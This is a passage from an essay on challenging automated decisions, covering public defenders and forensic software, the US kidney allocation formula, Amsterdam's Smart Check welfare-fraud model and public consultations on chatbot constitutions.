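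Britain inherited Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organizations make most significant decisions by software alone, provided they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. In the United States, California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 that let people opt out of some automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Instead of an opt-out, a business can often offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The agency gave businesses until January 2027 to comply. Neither the British nor the Californian rules give people a say in the criteria used to make these decisions.

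### What public defenders face in practice

A legal right is of little use to someone whose lawyer has no time to exercise it. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in or with American public defenders' offices, which represent defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. They asked about software the government uses to convict people, such as face recognition, gunshot detection and programs that interpret DNA mixtures.

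DNA and face recognition software depends on choices that a defense lawyer would need to know about. An analyst who runs a DNA program first estimates how many people contributed to the sample. She then picks two hypotheses to compare, for example that the sample came from the defendant and two strangers, or from three strangers. The program calculates how much more likely the DNA evidence would be under one hypothesis than the other. With face recognition, an officer chooses the photograph and the database, sometimes edits the photograph, and then decides which of the suggested faces looks like a match.

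The interviewees described three kinds of obstacles. The first was that developers, police and laboratories controlled what defenders could learn about how the software was built, tested and used. Several interviewees said that when a judge did allow close scrutiny, prosecutors and software companies withdrew the evidence. Withdrawing it may help the defendant, but then nobody examines the software, and the next defendant's lawyer has to start again.

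The second obstacle was that judges and jurors tended to accept the software's results uncritically. The third was the difficulty of getting expert help. Defenders relied on experts to tell them which documents to request and to explain flaws in court, but they struggled to find experts who were available and willing, or the money to pay them. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost three-quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload of 400 misdemeanors or 150 felonies per lawyer each year. In New Orleans, according to a 2019 report, some defenders had handled 19,000 misdemeanors in a year, which left seven minutes for each client.

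Seventeen interviews can't show how common these obstacles are, and prosecutors might describe the withdrawn evidence differently. But public defenders are trained lawyers who can ask a judge to order disclosure, while a benefits claimant who represents herself has the same difficulties without that training. The defenders were also mostly disputing whether software was reliable, which courts readily accept as a legal question. Challenging the standard the software applies would require the same information and a legal argument that has usually failed.

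### The case for limiting challenges

Trade secrets are the most common reason for refusing disclosure, and they deserve some protection. A company that must publish its formula may lose its investment to competitors, and agencies may then have fewer good tools to choose from. The courts in the Houston and Austrian cases both took this interest seriously but handled it differently. Smith left SAS's secrets intact and said the proper remedy was to overturn a policy that depended on them. The CJEU's approach lets the company keep its customers, but the person challenging the decision has to trust a regulator or judge to understand material she may never see. Abrahamson's remarks about COMPAS suggest that this is hard for a judge without expert help.

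Secrecy may also keep defendants from gaming the score. This argument is weak for most of what COMPAS measures, because defendants cannot change their past arrests. It is stronger for the interview, where a defendant who knew the weights might lie about his friends or drug use. A court could deal with that by letting the defendant's expert see the weights in confidence after the interview.

The time and work that legal challenges require are a more serious problem. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that layers of legal procedure have made American government less effective and harder to understand. In his example, regulators took three years to change one number in an air pollution standard, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the new rule. He proposes that courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI systems. One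 audit can support many decisions, so this would take less work than examining a system afresh in every appeal. But if an audit finds 95 per cent of 10,000 verdicts correct, the 500 people who received wrong ones would still need a way to challenge them.

The best argument for keeping standards out of individual appeals is that standards affect people who are not in court. If a French judge raised CNAF's 600-euro floor to 2,000 for one claimant, a neighbor with the same debt could fairly complain. Raising it for everyone would affect the agency's budget and its other checks, and a judge who has heard from only one family can't weigh those effects well. An elected legislature can hear from all sides, and voters can remove its members. Smith's deference to the school district reflects a similar view of the courts' role. He cited an appeals court that had upheld a Florida method for rating teachers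 while acknowledging that the method might be poor.

This argument assumes that a legislature, or someone answerable to it, chose the standard. In Wisconsin, the corrections department selected COMPAS and Northpointe chose the weights. Kentucky's legislature went further than Wisconsin's and required judges to consider a risk assessment, but such a law does not settle how much an arrest should count. Houston's school board decided to dismiss teachers with low scores, though it could not see the equations that produced the scores. When courts defer to public bodies in such cases, they also protect choices that those bodies never examined.

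Caputo proposes requiring an agency to go through a new legal process whenever an update to its AI system amounts to changing the rule it applies. This would return some of these choices to public debate. The requirement would cover a vendor quietly altering its weights, but it would not have covered the effect of inflation on CNAF's 600 euros, which involved no update.

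## Trials of giving affected people a say in the standard

Courts mostly let institutions choose their own standards, so anyone who wants a different standard has to persuade the institution. A few institutions have invited people to do so. American transplant officials spent ten years revising a formula in public, Amsterdam presented a welfare-fraud program to a council of benefit recipients, and two AI companies asked members of the public how their chatbots should behave.

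### Dividing donated kidneys in the United States

About 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney. When one becomes available, software ranks the patients who could receive it. By law, organs should go to patients on "medical criteria", but medicine can't determine whether a kidney should go to the person who has waited longest or the one who would gain the most years from it. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how officials changed the ranking. In an interview with the Russell Sage Foundation, *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, he calls such scores a "moral anesthetic" because they let people make a painful moral choice while appearing only to follow a number.

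The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the rules, began its review in 2003. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), a summary of Robinson's research, explains that kidneys from young donors were going to older patients with few years to live, while young patients got old kidneys and often needed another transplant later. The first idea was to give each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. Many doctors thought this was fair because it counts a year of life equally for everyone. But it would have shut out many older patients and, according to Robinson, punished people for having lacked good medical care. The network dropped the idea after people at public meetings called it unfair.

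Making the formula fairer to older patients reduced the years of life it was expected to add. UNOS (2012), the nonprofit that ran the network, estimated that an early version would add 34,026 years of life annually and give 10 per cent of kidneys to patients over 50. The version it proposed in 2012 would add 8,380 years and give patients over 50 52 per cent of kidneys. The early version also shared kidneys across the whole country, so concern for older patients does not explain the entire difference.

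Between these two versions, the network considered giving the best fifth of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest and the rest to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. American Medical News (2011) reported the network's forecast that people aged 65 and over would receive 11 per cent of transplants instead of 16 per cent. One patient with polycystic kidney disease objected that healthy habits had held off the disease for years, and that the plan would now penalize the patient for being older. The federal government stopped the plan. John Friedewald, the committee's chair, told KFF Health News that the committee dropped age matching after the Department of Justice objected that it could be illegal age discrimination.

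The rule that took effect in late 2014 kept only the first part, which directs the best 20 per cent of kidneys to the 20 per cent of patients with the longest expected survival. OPTN's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013) records 225 public comments on the proposal, 121 of them (54 per cent) in support.

Age still matters under this rule, because the network predicts survival from age, diabetes, earlier transplants and time on dialysis. A lower score means a longer expected life. *Fixing a Mismatch*, which argues for matching by age, compares two patients with the same score. The formula in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* shows why their scores are equal.

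| Part of the score | 27-year-old with diabetes, two failed transplants and eight years on dialysis | 64-year-old without diabetes, not yet on dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.064 | 1.833 |
| Earlier transplants | 0.161 | 0 |
| Dialysis | 0.475 | 0.130 |
| Diabetes | 1.262 | 0 |
| Total | 1.96 | 1.96 |

Age makes up nearly all of the older patient's score. The government's objection ended the matching of patients to donors by age, but the network could still use age to predict survival. Eidelson (2013) notes that critics called this version age discrimination too. Supporters of age matching have the opposite complaint, that the 27-year-old gets no credit for having more years of life to lose.

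Some later changes came from outside the consultation. The network offered organs first to patients within the donor's region, and few people had paid attention to the regions' boundaries. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because patients just across the state border had priority for organs donated there. OPTN (2019) then proposed replacing the regions used for kidneys with a circle of fixed radius. A 2023 policy restored waiting time to Black patients whose kidney function doctors had estimated with a race-based formula. According to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*, this increased transplants for these patients without reducing them for others, but getting onto the list remains a problem. Robinson makes the same criticism of the whole system. Regulators can close transplant centers with poor results,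 which discourages surgeons from listing risky patients, and changing the ranking formula doesn't help patients who aren't listed.

The network has also asked people to weigh its goals directly. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*, reports an exercise in which 431 people compared pairs of imaginary patients, such as a child and someone who can no longer have dialysis, and rated on a scale from 1 to 9 how much more one deserved priority. Software turned the answers into weights for a planned points system. Medical urgency received the most weight, and living near the donor's hospital received the least. But 65 per cent of participants worked at transplant hospitals and only 10 per cent were patients, and Larkin warned the committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey.

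The points system never took effect. Work on it stopped in July 2025 (OPTN, 2025). HRSA, the federal agency overseeing the network, ordered the pause until the network dealt with organs going to patients out of their ranked order (HRSA, *A Year in Review*, 2026). That may be a good reason, since better weights achieve little if hospitals bypass the ranking. The pause also shows that the participants' preferences were not binding.

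Robinson admires the process because it produced a compromise that most people could tolerate. *Aux algorithmes, citoyens !*, Le Clainche-Piel's (2024) review of his book, is more skeptical. She points out that the participants were a few representatives whom the institutions recognized, and that Robinson does not examine how programmers translated the agreed rules into code or how doctors apply them. Still, she cites audits showing that Black and Hispanic patients' access to transplants improved relative to white patients' after the change.

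### Amsterdam's welfare program

Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients while it was still building Smart Check, a program meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019 and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Smart Check scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and number of addresses. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people, spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save 2.4 million euros a year.

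In late 2021 the developers presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It called the use of age as a risk factor discriminatory and objected that the city was applying algorithms to citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also considered the program disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the program.

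City officials also had to choose a measure of fairness. They wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly, so they calculated the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version of the model, along with three other measures the city could have used.

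| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| All flagged applicants, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. The city rejected that measure because it thought it tested the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups. This is reasonable, but the measure the city chose also has a weakness. Judging by the figures, about 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the others did not need investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each whole group, it would have passed the city's test, even though it would have flagged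 28 per cent of the Dutch applicants who did not need investigating and 37 per cent of the non-Dutch ones. Honest applicants might reasonably care more about these rates than about the city's measure.

When the city tested the model on recent applications, it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The developers corrected this by changing how much each past case counted in training. For example, among applicants whose files had merited investigation, they gave less weight to non-Western nationals and more to Western nationals. The gap almost disappeared, but the model became less fair to parents. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

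In a 2023 pilot, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than the caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. The city gave a more favorable account in its summary on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and that the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published the counts behind its analysis, which makes its account easier to check. But those counts came from the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

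In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city estimated that the project had cost about 535,000 euros. The elected city council had learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

The Participation Council's advice was not enough to stop the program. The city stopped it twenty months later because of the pilot's results. The council's objection that the program was disproportionate would still have applied if the pilot had shown no bias, but the city had already proceeded once despite that objection. The city abolished the Participation Council in 2024 and returned to using caseworkers, although it had just measured bias in their work too.

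Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said recipients had always considered the old process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the cost of living and the requirement that recipients document every change in their lives. A consultation about a fraud program was unlikely to achieve that. But officials could not simply have guessed recipients' views. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that people who do not receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI, even when researchers reward them for accuracy.

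### Public input into chatbots' rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a chatbot's constitution, a list of principles that a language model uses during training to judge answers. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The participants resembled the American population in age, gender, income and region, but the organizers chose people who had some familiarity with AI. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

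Software divided the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. If 95 per cent of a group containing four-fifths of the participants support a statement, but only 30 per cent of the smaller group do, it scores about 0.29. A statement that 70 per cent of each group supports scores 0.49 and ranks higher, even though fewer participants support it overall. This keeps a large group from imposing its views on a small one, but it also leaves out the most contested questions. Statements about putting individual liberty before collective welfare, or giving priority to marginalized communities, did not make the list.

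The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for a model. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. A model trained on it did about as well as one trained on Anthropic's version in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and showed less bias across nine social categories. So public input can change how a model behaves, but Anthropic could still decide what to do with that input. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

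For *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, OpenAI had more than 1,000 people from several countries rank possible answers to contentious requests and explain their rankings. It compared these with rankings by a model that followed its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, adopted some of them and deferred or rejected others, including one to allow more tailored political content.

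Asking people about actual answers has an advantage over asking about principles, since two people can both vote for impartiality but disagree about which answer is impartial. But OpenAI relied on a model to interpret its document, and its own staff decided which amendments to accept. Both companies also heard from people mostly as potential chatbot users. A job applicant rejected by a language-model judge may want different rules from someone who uses a chatbot to write a cover letter.

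### Designs that would let people challenge verdicts

Other proposals would let people object while a system is in use. In *Design for operator contestability*, Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025) argue that designers should give operators tools for finding *defeaters*, which are reasons to stop accepting a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support it. Suppose a program flags a claimant because she has three addresses on file. Bank statements showing that she declared all her income would rebut the suspicion. Finding that the three addresses are one address spelled three ways would undercut it. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman add that operators need access to the relevant moral reasons, and the authority and mental capacity to act on what they find.

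These tools would help with the control problem because they give an operator something specific to look for, but they are less suited to challenging a standard. CNAF's 600-euro floor is a decision about which debts to pursue, not a belief about a household, so no fact in a claimant's file can rebut or undercut it. An operator who thinks the floor is too low needs the power to change the policy, and few agencies would give each controller that power. Under the proposal, the claimant also depends on the operator's willingness to look.

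Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, is concerned with machines that claim to make moral decisions. She lists five grounds on which an outsider could contest one:

- *ethical*: its decision violates a moral theory, duty or accepted guideline;
- *epistemological*: it relied on false, missing or biased information;
- *explainable*: it cannot give an adequate account of its reasons;
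- *empirical*: its reasoning produced unintended results in practice;
- *evaluative*: people cannot give it feedback, intervene or overrule it.

The challenger also states the machine's stage of development and whether the harm affects an individual, the people around them, a society or the world. Aijaz says human decisions must take priority over the machine's, whereas Rini would usually have people argue with such machines instead.

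Aijaz's list is useful for preparing a complaint, and the ethical ground allows challenges to the standard itself. But she accepts challenges based on any valid ethical theory, and theories conflict. A utilitarian could contest a machine for refusing to sacrifice one patient to save five, while a Kantian could contest it for agreeing. Her framework does not specify who would decide between them. Challengers also assign their own scores for how serious a problem is, so two people could rate the same harm very differently. Aijaz acknowledges that outsiders usually raise objections only after a product is in use, and that problems become easier to contest once they affect a whole community.

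*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* opposes giving any single machine the final word on what counts as misinformation. To test whether a filter is reliable, developers must know which claims are misinformation, but the reliability of the process they use to identify those claims is also in question. Expert consensus does not solve this, because it changes and experts sometimes agree for practical reasons. The paper favors having journalists, civil society groups and other human intermediaries contest one another's claims, with AI as only one more participant.

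The problem is less circular than the paper suggests. Auditors can check a sample of verdicts against independent evidence, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared health scores with laboratory results. The paper replies that developers can test only a tiny share of a filter's decisions. That is a good reason to keep outside critics, but testing is still useful. Competition also has the weakness that the paper finds in free speech, since a persuasive group can win the argument even when it is wrong.

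Competing judges suit public debate because readers can accept that two fact-checkers disagree. But a kidney can go to only one patient, and an agency must either pay a claim or deny it. Institutions that used several judges for such decisions would need a rule for settling disagreements, and that rule would become the new central standard. Competition would still show which cases are disputed if the judges differ, but language models built on the same base model might share its preferences. People without an organization to speak for them might also have no judge that represents their interests.

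### Whether participation has hidden values of its own

Participation can't remove value judgments from a standard, because somebody has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to count the answers. Larkin's kidney exercise shows how much the counting can matter. Health and research professionals made up about nine-tenths of the participants. An alternative count gave equal weight to each of six groups, four of them professional. This reduced the professionals' share of the total weight to two-thirds and raised the patients' share from 10 to 17 per cent, but it also gave each member of the general public roughly 65 times as much weight as each hospital professional.

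Lay participants bring their own values too. In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a Seattle doctor, could keep people with kidney failure alive on dialysis but had only four machines. He left the choice among medically suitable patients to a committee of local people that included a minister, a housewife and a banker. The committee had no clear rules, and reporters suggested that it favored men who supported families. A patient who lived unconventionally might have preferred a formula written by experts. The committee closed after a public outcry.

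*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) accepts that conflicts between values are unavoidable and proposes that people with different stakes negotiate them. To help, it arranges values in a circle, with competing ones, such as privacy and explainability, on opposite sides. The diagram itself influences the negotiation by showing certain values as opposed. Someone who thinks people need explanations to protect their privacy would draw it differently.

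The objection refutes the claim that participation produces a neutral standard. It does not show that consultation is pointless, because an evaluator who consults nobody has also decided whose views count. Consultation can make the choices easier to see and dispute. Larkin published the results under both counts, so a patient can find out whether the counting method changed the priorities. Participants can also object to how the consultation works, although an institution that controls the procedure may ignore that objection too.

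Participation can make a standard harder to challenge. Amsterdam could truthfully have told claimants that welfare recipients helped design Smart Check, since the developers removed variables on their advice. But that statement would have left out that those recipients wanted the city to abandon Smart Check. This comes close to what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering. An evaluator can avoid it by publishing the participants' advice in full and explaining why it rejected any part of that advice.

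A stronger safeguard is to promise in advance what will happen if participants object. Such a promise needs limits, because a majority might vote to treat a minority unjustly. Even after years of public debate, the American government was right to check whether age matching was legal. The promise can also have drawbacks. If Amsterdam had promised to stop when the Participation Council said no, it would have spared people the pilot and saved some of the money, but it might never have discovered its caseworkers' bias.
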